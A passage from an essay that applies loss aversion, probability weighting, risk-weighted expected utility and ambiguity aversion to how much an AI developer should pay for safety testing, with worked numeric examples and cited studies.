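A developer may instead regard the risk it already runs as normal. It then counts the cost of testing as a loss and the lower risk as a gain. The benefit has to exceed 2.25 times the cost, so the developer will pay at most 0.9 ÷ 2.25 = 0.40 units for each percentage point of risk reduction. It would turn down the two weeks of testing for 0.05 units, even though they lower its expected loss by 0.09 units.

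Managers can easily think this way because the cost of a delay appears in the next quarter's accounts, while nobody sees the catastrophe that the tests prevented. But the reasoning is inconsistent, because a catastrophe would leave the developer far below its present wealth. Making one less likely therefore avoids a loss, just as saving the money does.

The effect reverses if the developer has already budgeted for the tests. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) builds on the idea that people do not count money spent on regular, budgeted purchases as a loss. If the budget for tests is *d*, the reference point is 100 − d, so spending the money as planned does not count as a loss. Canceling the tests gains *d* but adds a percentage point to the chance of losing 90 units, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The developer therefore keeps the tests as long as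 they cost less than 1.98 units. This limit is slightly below 2.25 × 0.9 because, if the catastrophe happened, the money saved would reduce a loss instead of adding to a gain.

So the same developer might refuse both to add tests that cost 0.5 units and to cancel those tests if they were already in the budget. It is unclear how often people treat such payments as planned spending. According to *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, researchers have not settled whether people see even a compulsory health insurance premium as a loss.

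### Measuring from what the developer expected

In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, people compare what happens with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $50,000 sees $40,000 as a loss. Someone who was unsure what to expect compares the result with each outcome that seemed possible. A developer that knowingly runs a 2 percent risk of catastrophe will therefore be badly disappointed if it happens and slightly relieved if it does not.

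Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. The theory pairs every outcome with every expectation, according to their probabilities. With probability p(1 − p), the developer ends up with 10 units and compares them with the 100 it might have had, a loss of 90. With the same probability, it ends up with 100 units and compares them with 10, a gain of 90. The loss weighs more than the gain, so the uncertainty has a net cost of

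k × p(1 − p) × 90, where k = η(λ − 1).

Here λ is the loss-aversion factor and η is the weight of these gains and losses relative to the money itself. Adding this cost to the expected loss of 90p shows that a small reduction in risk is worth the risk-neutral price multiplied by

1 + k(1 − 2p).

With *k* equal to 1, the multiple is 1.96 when the baseline probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, so the developer pays 1.76 units per percentage point for small reductions in that probability. The multiple falls to 1 at a baseline of 50 percent and to 0.6 at 70 percent. Making an unlikely catastrophe less likely leaves less room for disappointment, but when catastrophe is likely, the same reduction mainly raises a hope that will probably be disappointed.

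Macé and Peter (2021) use this theory in *The Impact of Loss Aversion on Optimal Prevention* to study how much prevention people choose. They find a similar threshold. Loss aversion raises prevention if the probability of loss is below the threshold and lowers it if the probability is above. Under plausible conditions, the threshold is high enough for the positive effect to dominate. A status-quo bias that makes people more sensitive to a loss raises the threshold further. Peter describes the result as an overreaction to low-probability risks, which implies that the extra spending may be a mistake.

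The multiple depends heavily on *k*. Kőszegi and Rabin consider values above 1 plausible, because people's choices imply such a value whenever losses weigh at least twice as much as gains. If *k* is 1.25, the multiple is 2.2 at a baseline risk of 2 percent, but it turns negative above 90 percent. A developer that was 95 percent sure of catastrophe would then refuse a small reduction in the risk even if it were free. Kőszegi and Rabin defend this odd result as a description of people, which is hardly a reason for a company to act that way. They cite the suggestion that a small chance of release can make a prisoner worse off, because it makes staying in prison harder to bear.

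### Why the timing of the decision matters

The multiple of 1.96 applies when the developer commits to paying for the tests long before the outcome. By the time it knows whether the release went well, it is used to having paid for them, so the payment doesn't count as a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin think most insurance decisions are like this.

Suppose instead that the developer expected to release its model at a 2 percent risk, and the day before the release its engineers unexpectedly offer to halve the risk. The payment counts as a loss because the developer did not expect to make it. A catastrophe would also be a loss, so the loss-aversion factor applies to both and almost cancels, and the most the developer will pay falls back to about 0.90 units. A developer with these preferences will therefore pay about twice as much for safety if it decides early, although the risk, the cost and the possible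 damage are the same.

Other risks also reduce what a loss-averse person will pay to avoid a small gamble. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person with $1 million who faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. Someone who expects no other risk will pay $48 to avoid the gamble. If the person also faces an unavoidable risk of about $100, the price falls to about $9, and with a risk of about $1,000 it falls to 56 cents. The price falls because a small loss then only shifts a result that was already uncertain.

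A developer whose value rises and falls by several units in an ordinary month may likewise hardly notice paying one unit, but it would still notice losing 90. These fluctuations make safety more attractive because they reduce the pain of the payment more than the pain of the catastrophe. If the gains and losses matter as much as the money itself, and losses count twice as much as gains, the last-minute price rises from 0.90 to about 1.1 units.

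### Measuring from the best guaranteed outcome

*The prevention puzzle* (Bleichrodt, 2022) lists loss aversion among the causes of too little prevention, which is the opposite of Macé and Peter's conclusion. The difference comes from the reference point. As Peter explains, Bleichrodt uses a straight value function and a maxmin reference point, which is the best outcome that the decision maker can guarantee. The developer's worst outcome is 10 units if it does not buy the tests and 10 − d if it does, so 10 is the most it can guarantee and therefore its reference point.

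Measured from there, avoiding the catastrophe is a gain of 90 units, and suffering it without having paid for tests is neither a gain nor a loss. The developer can incur a loss only by paying for the tests and then suffering the catastrophe anyway. Each unit it pays therefore counts once if all goes well and 2.25 times if it does not, an average weight of

(1 − p) + 2.25p = 1 + 1.25p,

where *p* is the risk that remains after the purchase. Loss aversion lowers the value of prevention at every baseline, but when the risk is low the effect is tiny. A reduction from 2 to 1 percent is worth 0.89 units instead of 0.90. Around a baseline of 70 percent, a small reduction is worth only 0.48 units per percentage point.

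The table compares the prices for small purchases. The row for expectations assumes that *k* is 1 and that the developer decides early.

| Reference point | Price at a 2% baseline | Price at 50% | Price at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending and no accident | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cost counts as a loss, safety as a gain | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tests already in the budget | 1.98 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
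| What the developer expected | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Best guaranteed outcome | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

*Units paid per percentage point.*

### Which reference point do people use?

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2019) tried to find out which reference points people use in an experiment with high stakes. The most common were the status quo and the best guaranteed outcome. If a developer's status quo is a year with no spending and no accident, both reference points imply a price close to 0.90 units at a baseline of 2 percent, so loss aversion would hardly affect what the developer pays.

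But there is also evidence that people judge gains and losses against what they expected. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study of the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants hold a suitcase with an unknown prize and a "bank" offers to buy it. Contestants turned down better offers when they had received bad news in the last few rounds, as if they were still comparing the offers with the prizes they had hoped for.

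Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of loss aversion only partly explains what people pay for insurance. They describe data on homeowners who could pay about $100 a year more to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. The chance of a claim was about 5 percent, so the extra cover was worth only $25 on average, but most customers bought it. The theory predicts that people will pay more than $25, but only about $49 if *k* is 1. Loss aversion alone would explain a price of $100 only if *k* were above 3, so something else must also affect the decision, perhaps an exaggerated sense of the risk. Kőszegi and Rabin leave probability weighting out of their theory and warn that some of its predictions about unlikely losses will therefore be wrong.

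Loss aversion may also have little effect on prevention outside the laboratory. In *Loss Aversion and Health Behaviors*, Bessey (2021) offered 170 students in South Korea and 176 in the United States a series of six coin flips. In the American version, students could win $6 or lose an amount that rose from $2 to $7. Those who refused more of the bets, and so were more loss averse, were no less likely to smoke or binge drink and no more likely to exercise. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect, and people may treat losses of health differently from losses of money. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a board's dislike of losing money will affect how much it spends on safety.

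### Diminishing sensitivity and very large losses

A curved value function changes these prices further. Suppose a measure costs $200 million and could prevent a loss of $2 trillion, which is 10,000 times as much. With an exponent of 0.88, the loss feels only about 3,300 times as bad as the cost (10,000^0.88). A risk-neutral developer would buy the measure if it lowered the probability of the loss by at least 1 in 10,000. A developer that measured both amounts from its present wealth would need a reduction of about 1 in 3,300, three times as large. The factor of 2.25 cancels again, so the difference comes entirely from the curve.

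In the running example, the price of reducing the risk from 2 to 1 percent falls from 0.90 units to 0.48, and the price of the two weeks of testing falls proportionally more, from 0.09 to 0.036. The curve is steepest near the reference point, so small payments weigh most heavily for their size, at least when the developer judges each one separately.

Prospect theory's value function becomes flatter as losses grow, so the last units lost in a catastrophe matter least to the developer. A concave value function becomes steeper as wealth falls, so it has the opposite effect at low baselines. Prospect theory's function may describe how people react to reports of very large losses, but it poorly describes a company that has to survive on its last 10 units.

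Kőszegi and Rabin add gains and losses to an ordinary concave value function instead of replacing it. In their example, a person faces an even chance of ending up with $500,000 or $1.5 million. Whatever the person had expected, they would pay between about $128,000 and $139,000 to avoid this gamble. With the concave function alone, the amount would be about $134,000. For the gamble of winning or losing $100, the amount ranges from $71 down to minus $33, so some people would want to be paid to give the gamble up.

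Kőszegi and Rabin chose the numbers in this example so that ordinary value would dominate when the stakes are large. But the assumption is sensible, since losing most of one's wealth does more harm than the disappointment that comes with it. The multiple of 1.96 depends on disappointment growing in proportion to the loss, so it is probably too high for a catastrophe that takes 90 of the developer's 100 units. For such a loss, the curvature of the developer's ordinary value function probably matters more than loss aversion.

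### Developers that see themselves as behind

Diminishing sensitivity also affects a developer that has fallen short of its target. Suppose a developer worth 100 units wants to be worth 110, perhaps because a rival already is. It counts its current position as a loss of 10. It could cut its tests short for a chance to catch up, but this would raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

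A risk-neutral developer would take the shortcut if it had more than a 9 percent chance of winning the 10 units. With prospect theory's curved function, the developer that is behind needs only about a 6.6 percent chance, while one that is content with the same 100 units needs about 15.6 percent. The contented developer sees the 10 units as a gain and the catastrophe as a loss, which counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The developer that is behind sees the missing 10 units as a loss too, and they lie on the steepest part of the curve.

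But a developer that is behind will pay more than a contented one for some safety measures. If a measure costs only money and doesn't affect the chance of catching up, the contented developer will pay 0.48 units to reduce the risk from 2 to 1 percent. The developer that is behind will pay 0.75, because it is already 10 units below its target and losing slightly more matters less to it. It will resist measures that take time, because it needs that time to catch up.

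Research on companies broadly supports the idea that those below their targets take more risk. In 1987, James March and Zur Shapira reviewed interviews and surveys of executives about risk. Executives generally accepted more risk when results were below target, but became cautious when the company's survival was in doubt. In 1988, Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas compared the returns of American companies with the typical return in their industries. Companies with higher returns had more variable returns if they were above the typical return, but among companies below it, those with the lowest returns had the most variable ones. Prospect theory would predict this second pattern if companies sought risk when they were behind.

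Neither result shows that a trailing AI developer will neglect safety. Executives may not behave the way they say they do. Poor management could make a company's returns both low and variable without anyone choosing to take more risk, and a link between low and variable returns can appear by chance when both are calculated from the same few years of data. The research also concerns risks to a company's own profits, not to the public. March and Shapira's finding about survival suggests that a developer might become more careful if it thought a catastrophe would destroy it.

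How people feel about their reference point may affect their choices as much as the reference point itself. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which these feelings helped predict risky choices. People who felt good about their reference point were often loss averse, while those who felt bad about it often gave gains more weight than losses. The participants were individuals, and a board with several members and outside investors may react differently.

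According to Kőszegi and Rabin, people who foresaw a good chance of losing money are less willing to gamble to win it back. A developer that never expected to lead may therefore feel no urge to catch up, while one that has just lost the lead may feel a strong urge. Kőszegi and Rabin also cite work by Barberis and Xiong showing that prospect theory does not always predict more risk-taking after a setback. A small loss leaves a person close to the reference point, where the kink makes many gambles unattractive.

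A trailing developer can also have sound commercial reasons to gamble if the leading company is worth far more than its rivals. So when a trailing company cuts its testing short, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is making a good bet or trying to escape the feeling of being behind.

### Should loss aversion count?

The strongest reason for ignoring loss aversion is that it makes the value of safety depend on how the developer describes its choice. At a baseline of 2 percent, the same percentage point is worth 0.40 units to a developer that thinks of the safety spending as a new expense and 1.98 to one that has already budgeted for it, even though the final outcomes and their probabilities are the same. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* gives a similar example from medicine, in which the condition on which a loss-averse person should act depends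 on whether they think of prevention as gaining health or as avoiding a loss of health.

A developer that follows its loss aversion can therefore waste money. Suppose one team refuses to add tests that cost 0.5 units and would remove one percentage point of risk, while another team refuses to drop tests that cost 1.5 units and remove the same amount. Making both changes would save the company 1 unit and leave its risk the same, so anyone looking only at final outcomes would make them.

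However, disappointment is unpleasant, and a decision that ignores it leaves out something people care about. After a survivable catastrophe, the founders would see years of work destroyed, and employees who had planned their lives around their shares would suffer more than people who had never expected to be rich. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that their formula could measure well-being if people experience gains and losses this way.

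They nevertheless doubt that it should count in full, for two reasons. People often judge a loss in isolation, although a later gain may soon cancel it. People also underestimate how quickly they will get used to a new situation, so they give too much weight to the disappointment when they decide. Both suggest that the right measure lies closer to the ordinary value of the outcomes. The model in Bleichrodt (2006) allows this adjustment by dividing utility into a normative part and a psychological part. An adviser could then use the first to recommend a decision and the second to predict what the client will do.

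In the running example, this limits the extra spending. With *k* equal to 1, a developer that measures gains and losses against its expectations would pay up to 1.77 units to reduce the risk from 2 to 1 percent, with 0.90 for the reduction in expected loss and 0.87 for the reduction in expected disappointment. If people would recover so quickly that the disappointment deserved only a tenth of this weight, the developer would pay up to 0.99 units, slightly more than the 0.90 a risk-neutral developer would pay.

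For a terminal catastrophe such as extinction, even this smaller addition disappears, because nobody would be left to feel disappointed. People may dread the event beforehand, and Kőszegi and Rabin note that such anxiety affects both well-being and choices. But dread is a harm people suffer now from living with the risk, so a developer would have to estimate it separately and could not calculate it by multiplying the loss by 2.25.

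### Risks that fall on other people

A company may be entitled to act on its loss aversion when only its own money is at stake, but not when a catastrophe would fall mainly on others. Suppose a measure costs the developer $230 million and lowers the public's expected losses by $500 million. A loss-averse developer that treats its payment as a loss and the public's safety as a gain would require a benefit of at least $517.5 million, so it would reject the measure. That decision would leave society $270 million worse off on average.

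Shareholders can reasonably ask a board to respect their dislike of losses when it invests their money. But the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to that rule, and they do not receive the money the company saves. The company therefore has no right to give the money it spends on their safety extra weight, just as a driver who hates being late has no right to give each lost minute more than double weight when deciding how fast to pass a school.

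The people an AI system could harm also have reference points. Most of them probably measure from a future in which no AI system harms them, so they would count any added risk as a loss and any payment for accepting it as a gain. If they gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, and the developer had to buy their consent, they would ask for $2.25 for every dollar of expected harm. The public's loss aversion would therefore increase the value of safety.

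Loss aversion does not justify multiplying the value of a statistical life by 2.25. Economists estimate that value from choices that already reflect whatever loss aversion people had, so a developer that applied the factor would count loss aversion twice.

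## Should a change in probability count for more or less than its size?

Under expected utility theory, a fall in risk from 10 to 9 percent is worth the same as a fall from 1 percent to zero, apart from any difference in how much the money spent matters to the developer. But most people care much more about eliminating a danger than about making it slightly smaller. Some philosophers argue that even a perfectly rational person may give different weights to equal changes in probability, so a developer that does this isn't necessarily making a mistake.

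### The last bullet

Kahneman and Tversky included the Russian roulette problem in their 1979 paper on prospect theory and credited it to Richard Zeckhauser. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to go from four bullets to three. The dead-anyway effect implies that a player without heirs should do the opposite.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is the certainty effect. People react more strongly to a change that makes something certain or impossible than to an equal change between two intermediate probabilities. Prospect theory represents this by replacing each probability *p* with a decision weight w(p). For losses, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula

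w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

The curve rises steeply from zero, flattens in the middle and steepens again near 100 percent. The table applies it to the running example, in which a catastrophe loses the developer 90 units. The developer has a straight value function, so without the weighting it would give up 0.90 units for each percentage point of risk removed.

| Fall in probability | Fall in decision weight (points) | Price in units |
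|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0 | 4.0 | 3.57 |
| 2% to 1% | 2.3 | 2.04 |
| 10% to 9% | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 50% to 49% | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The same formula reproduces the usual answer to the roulette problem. Removing the only bullet lowers the decision weight on death by 23 percentage points, while going from four bullets to three lowers it by 11. Even a player with no use for money after death would give up 23 percent of the value of staying alive to remove the only bullet, and 20 percent to go from four to three.

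The certainty effect also makes people's choices depend on how a reduction in risk is described. In 1982, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that a vaccine was more attractive when they described it as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains than as halving the overall risk. An engineer could likewise tell a board that some tests remove one type of failure completely, or that they lower the total risk from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. Both descriptions may be true, but the board will probably approve a larger budget if it hears the first.

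### Too little prevention in the middle range

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *When Risk Perception Gets in the Way* (2022), use probability weighting to explain why people buy insurance but neglect their health. Full insurance removes a financial risk, so the certainty effect makes it attractive. Giving up smoking only reduces the risk of illness, and people who are insensitive to changes in mid-range probabilities underestimate how much it helps. Baillon and colleagues conclude that most people do too little to prevent risks with a probability between 10 and 80 percent.

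Emirmahmutoglu and her coauthors give the full argument in *Misperceptions of Uncertainty and Their Applications to Prevention* (2020). They compare a person who weights probabilities with a twin who has the same value function but takes probabilities at face value. If spending costs both of them the same whether or not the loss happens, the slope of the weighting curve determines who spends more. Where the slope is below 1, a one-point cut in the probability of loss counts as less than one point, and the person spends less than the twin. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the slope is below 1 for probabilities between about 10.5 and 84 percent. Estimates from 30 countries put the range at 8 to 84 percent on average.

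Smoking falls within this range. According to Emirmahmutoglu's figures for Dutch boys born in 2006, 27 percent of smokers will die before 70, compared with 11 percent of those who live healthily. The formula shrinks this difference from almost 17 percentage points to about 13.

The range moves if money matters more in one outcome than in the other. The logarithmic developer needs money most after a survivable catastrophe. When weighting makes an unlikely catastrophe feel more likely, it also makes the developer more concerned about having paid for tests that failed to prevent it. Weighting therefore starts to lower the price this developer will pay for safety at a baseline of about 5 percent instead of 10.5 percent. If the catastrophe is terminal, the developer will not miss the money afterward, and that baseline rises to about 13 percent. Emirmahmutoglu shows that more severe financial losses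 shift the range of underprevention toward lower probabilities, at least when people pay for prevention in money and become less risk averse as they get richer.

### What happens below 5 percent?

A developer with a baseline risk of 2 percent is below all these turning points, so according to the formula it should overvalue safety. It would value the two weeks of testing at 0.18 units, twice the risk-neutral value. But the formula is reliable only between about 5 and 95 percent, and other curves that fit the middle of the range give a different answer at 2 percent.

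One of them, the neo-additive function, jumps at zero and at 100 percent and is a straight line in between. Suppose each jump is 10 points, so that each percentage point in between counts as 0.8. A developer with this function would pay 9.7 units to remove the last percentage point of risk, but only 0.72 to remove any other. It would pay 0.07 units for the two weeks of testing, less than the 0.09 they are worth to a risk-neutral developer. So two curves that give similar weights to moderate probabilities lead to opposite conclusions about whether this developer spends too much or too little.

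Emirmahmutoglu and Baillon studied rare events in an experiment with 99 people who could win or lose €300. The participants compared bets on draws from a bag whose contents were unknown with bets that had known probabilities of at most 5.5 percent. Most gave unlikely events more weight when considering them separately than when considering them together, especially when they could lose money. About a third were close to consistent. This suggests that people exaggerate rare dangers when someone points them out.

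Experience can have the opposite effect. Emirmahmutoglu cites research in which people who learned about an unlikely event from repeated trials, rather than from a description, partly neglected it. A company that has released 20 models without a catastrophe has had this kind of experience. If each release carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the company would still have a 67 percent chance of seeing none in 20 releases, so its record is only weak evidence that the risk is lower.

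### Protection that might fail

Researchers have also tested the certainty effect with insurance that sometimes doesn't pay. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full insurance, but only $500 if there was a 1 percent chance that the insurer would refuse a claim. A group of 75 money managers wanted a 25 percent discount for the same 1 percent risk in a policy insuring an investment.

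Expected utility theory can't explain such large discounts. A student with a logarithmic value function who would pay $700 for the reliable policy should pay $693 for the less reliable one. Wakker and colleagues calculated the discount for 20 concave value functions, some of them extremely risk averse, and none implied a discount above 1.4 percent.

They attribute the result to probability weighting, since the unreliable policy reduces the risk of an uncovered fire from 0.5 percent to 0.005 percent but doesn't remove it. However, with a linear value function, Tversky and Kahneman's formula implies a discount of only about 4 percent. Either people's real weighting is much steeper near zero, or they dislike an unreliable insurer for other reasons, such as a possible dispute after a fire.

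The survey questions were hypothetical, but *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* found a similar pattern among 181 participants. The amount they would pay for insurance fell sharply as the risk of default rose. The results imply that an insurer should avoid even a very small risk of default.

Insurance of this kind has the same form as prevention, because both lower the probability of a loss without removing it. Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021), in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, used this equivalence in an experiment with 117 students in Rotterdam. In one choice, a student could pay €1.40 to lower the chance of losing €17.50 from 10 percent to 2 percent. In every choice, the price equaled the average loss the protection would prevent.

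Students bought more protection when the loss was more likely. On average, each 10-point rise in the baseline made them about 4 points more likely to buy it. With a straight value function, prospect theory predicts the opposite pattern. When the students chose between simple gambles, most of them did behave as prospect theory predicts, avoiding risk when a loss was unlikely and seeking it when a loss was likely. But the theory failed to predict when they would buy protection, and Lambregts and colleagues mention a field experiment on health in the Philippines in which it also failed.

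Masuda and Lee (2017), in *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, found more support for probability weighting. Students in Osaka and Seoul received 1,100 units of laboratory money and could spend up to 300 to make a loss of 800 less likely. A risk-neutral student would spend 200, which would reduce the risk to 50 percent. Prudent students, meaning those who dislike uncertainty most when they are poor, spent less whether the loss would come that day or a week later. Expected utility theory predicts this for an immediate loss but not for a later one, and Masuda and Lee show that probability weighting can account for both. But the risk-neutral choice left a 50 percent risk, where the weighting curve is flat, so the result is a poor guide to what people do about a 2 percent risk.

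### Can unequal weights be rational?

Tversky and Kahneman offer prospect theory as a description of how people choose, not a recommendation. They also doubt that competition corrects such habits, because people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to weight probabilities in proportion. If two reductions of one percentage point apply to the probability of the same loss, a board that paid 3.57 units for one and refused to pay 0.60 for the other has no obvious defense.

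The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different kind of weighting as rational. She argues in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) that to make a decision, people need the values of the outcomes, their probabilities, and an attitude to risk that neither of these captures. Two people may agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet one may care more about what happens if things go badly.

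Buchak's example is a choice between a job at a start-up and a dull but stable job. The stable job has a value of 4. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of a value of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than that of the stable job. Buchak calculates the same figure in steps. A worker who chooses the start-up is sure of at least 1, and has an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 percent chance of at least another 2, and a 1 percent chance of 1 more after that.

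Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, replaces the probability q of each of these extra benefits with r(q), where *r* is a risk function. If r(q) = q², a benefit with an 80 percent chance gets a weight of 0.64, and one with a 30 percent chance gets 0.09. The start-up is then worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, so the worker should take the stable job. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) explains that an outcome's weight depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better.

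The developer in the running example is sure of at least 10 units and has a chance of 1 − p of getting 90 more. With the squared risk function, its position is worth

10 + (1 − p)² × 90.

A small reduction in *p* is therefore worth 2(1 − p) times its face value. At a baseline of 2 percent the multiple is 1.96, and the developer would pay 1.77 units to reduce the risk from 2 to 1 percent. The multiple falls to 1 at 50 percent and 0.2 at 90 percent. This function lacks the strong certainty effect of prospect theory's curve, so reducing the risk from 1 percent to zero is worth only about 1 percent more than reducing it from 2 to 1 percent.

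These are the same prices as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model of loss aversion when *k* is 1. Emirmahmutoglu shows that their model implies the weighting function p × [1 + k(1 − p)], which equals 1 − (1 − p)² when *k* = 1. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the extra weight comes from disappointment, which fades with time and which nobody would feel after human extinction. But in Buchak's theory it comes from giving priority to the worse outcomes, which applies even if nobody is left to be disappointed. For a terminal catastrophe, a developer with the squared function would pay twice as much for a small reduction in probability as one that maximizes expected utility, whatever the baseline.

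But the theory doesn't require anyone to use this function. A linear risk function gives expected utility, and Buchak also allows people to care more about the best outcomes. One of her examples is r(q) = √q, which makes a small reduction in a 2 percent risk worth 0.51 times what it is worth under expected utility. So her theory permits a developer to pay about twice as much as a risk-neutral one or about half as much.

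It doesn't justify the common answer to the roulette problem either. The table shows how much a player without heirs would give up.

| Theory | To remove the only bullet | To go from four to three |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 17% | 33% |
| Prospect theory's weights | 23% | 20% |
| Buchak's theory, squared function | 31% | 56% |

*Percent of the value of staying alive.*

The squared function raises both prices, but the second is still higher. Someone who would pay more to remove the last bullet needs another justification, such as having a family that would need the money.

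### Objections to Buchak's theory

Critics often object that theories of this kind expose people to a sure loss. Suppose someone with the squared function owns two tickets. One pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if it lands tails. Judged separately, each ticket is worth $25, because squaring a one-half chance gives it a weight of one quarter. If the owner sells each ticket for $30, they give up a certain $100 for $60.

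The owner can avoid this by considering both tickets together. Selling the first one replaces a certain $100 with the sale price and an even chance of $100, so the owner should ask at least $75 for it. They can then sell the second for $25 and lose nothing. People who follow the theory therefore avoid this trap if they count everything they own, which is harder for a company whose teams decide separately. Buchak replies to several arguments that only expected utility is rational, including the argument from sure loss, and concludes that none succeeds.

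Another objection, made in *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), is that Buchak is right about which preferences are rational but wrong about how a person's values, beliefs and attitudes should combine to produce them. An expected utility theorist can reach the same choices by counting risk as part of the outcome. Ending with 10 units may be worse after a gamble than after playing safe, for example because the developer regrets the gamble. Buchak denies that her theory is just expected utility with more complicated outcomes. The dispute matters little for pricing safety, because both sides would let the developer pay 1.77 units.

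Critics can also question the evidence for the theory. Buchak relies partly on the Allais paradox, in which removing an identical prize from two gambles changes which one people prefer, as it did for the money managers who bet on the Dow Jones index. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that the way people actually choose may be irrelevant to how they ought to choose, even when it conflicts with expected utility theory. Buchak replies that people who choose this way can have consistent values and reason consistently from them, so the pattern is more than a common error.

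If Buchak is right, a developer's owners may choose their own attitude to risks that fall on them. But, as with loss aversion, they have no right to apply that attitude to risks that fall on the public. So owners who care most about the best outcomes could not use the square-root function to justify halving their safety budget.

### When nobody knows the odds

The developer's engineers can't know a 2 percent risk as exactly as a casino knows the odds of roulette, and they may think the true figure is anywhere from almost nothing to 4 percent. Economists call this uncertainty about probabilities ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg showed in the early 1960s why it might matter, using two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single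 estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, because red and black can't both have less than a one-half chance of being drawn from it.

This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. Expected utility theory doesn't allow for it, so a developer that thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 4 percent should act as if it were 2 percent. An ambiguity-averse developer gives extra weight to whichever possibility is worse for it.

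Whether this raises the value of safety depends on what is uncertain. Suppose the developer gives the worse possibility a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half and has a straight value function. The table compares three measures that each lower the risk by one percentage point on average.

| Measure | Fall in risk if things are better than expected | Fall in risk if things are worse than expected | Price in units |
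|---|---|---|---|
| Halves a risk that is either 0 or 4% | 0 | 2 points | 1.20 |
| Takes one point off a risk that is either 1% or 3% | 1 point | 1 point | 0.90 |
| Lowers a known 2% risk to zero or has no effect | 2 points | 0 | 0.60 |

The first measure helps most when the danger is greatest, so it reduces the uncertainty as well as the risk. The last measure adds uncertainty because nobody knows whether it will work.

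The formal results follow this pattern. In 2011, Arthur Snow showed that an ambiguous baseline risk leads an ambiguity-averse person to spend more on prevention. Peter and Ying found that doubt about whether protection will work reduces demand for it. Emirmahmutoglu reports that Alary, Gollier and Treich found in 2013 that ambiguity aversion could raise or lower prevention in a model with many possible outcomes.

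Ambiguity may also make people less sensitive to changes in probability, even if they do not dislike it. In one model that Emirmahmutoglu describes, a person gives some weight to an estimate of the risk and the rest to two extremes, that the loss is certain and that it is impossible. Prevention changes only the estimate, so if the extremes get 20 percent of the weight, a one-point reduction in risk counts as only 0.8 points, as with the neo-additive function. More ambiguity therefore always lowers prevention in this model. More aversion to ambiguity lowers it further only if spending hurts more after the loss than without it, as it does for a risk-averse developer after a survivable catastrophe.

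Lambregts and colleagues tested the predictions of Snow and of Peter and Ying by hiding the contents of the bags that determined students' losses. When students didn't know how likely the protection was to fail, they were about 5 percentage points less likely to buy it. Hiding the baseline risk made no clear difference overall, but it made students about 6 points more likely to buy protection when the true risk was 40 percent or less, as Snow predicts. Ambiguity aversion may not be the cause, because students who disliked ambiguity in other choices did not react more strongly than the rest. Most students avoided ambiguity when a loss was unlikely and sought it when a loss was likely.

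An AI developer is often unsure both how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe and how many dangerous faults two more weeks of testing would find. If the developer is ambiguity-averse, the first uncertainty makes the tests more valuable to it and the second makes them less valuable. Trying the tests on older models with known faults would reduce the second uncertainty. An expected utility maximizer would pay for such a trial only if the result might change its decision, while an ambiguity-averse developer might also pay to narrow the range of possibilities.

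### Can a reduction be too small to count?

Prospect theory's critics worry that people give small probabilities too much weight, and some philosophers think very small ones should get none. The main reason is a problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return, such as a trillion years of happy life. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the promise has any chance of being true, a large enough benefit gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value, unless your value function has an upper limit.

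Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should avoid this conclusion by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, because each person has only one life and can't rely on such bets paying off on average over a long series. Proposed thresholds differ enormously. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk such men ignore. Monton's own threshold was about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

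A threshold creates its own problems. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that anyone who refuses to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits must accept strange consequences in other cases. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000. One project has a 1.01-in-10,000 chance of saving a million people, and another has a 0.99-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion. The rule favors the first project, although the second is almost as likely to succeed and would save a thousand times as many people. Someone who instead accepts every trade of a slightly smaller chance for a vastly larger benefit will, after enough trades, end up accepting the mugger's offer. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reached a similar dilemma, in which a person can avoid both results only by preferring one option to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third.

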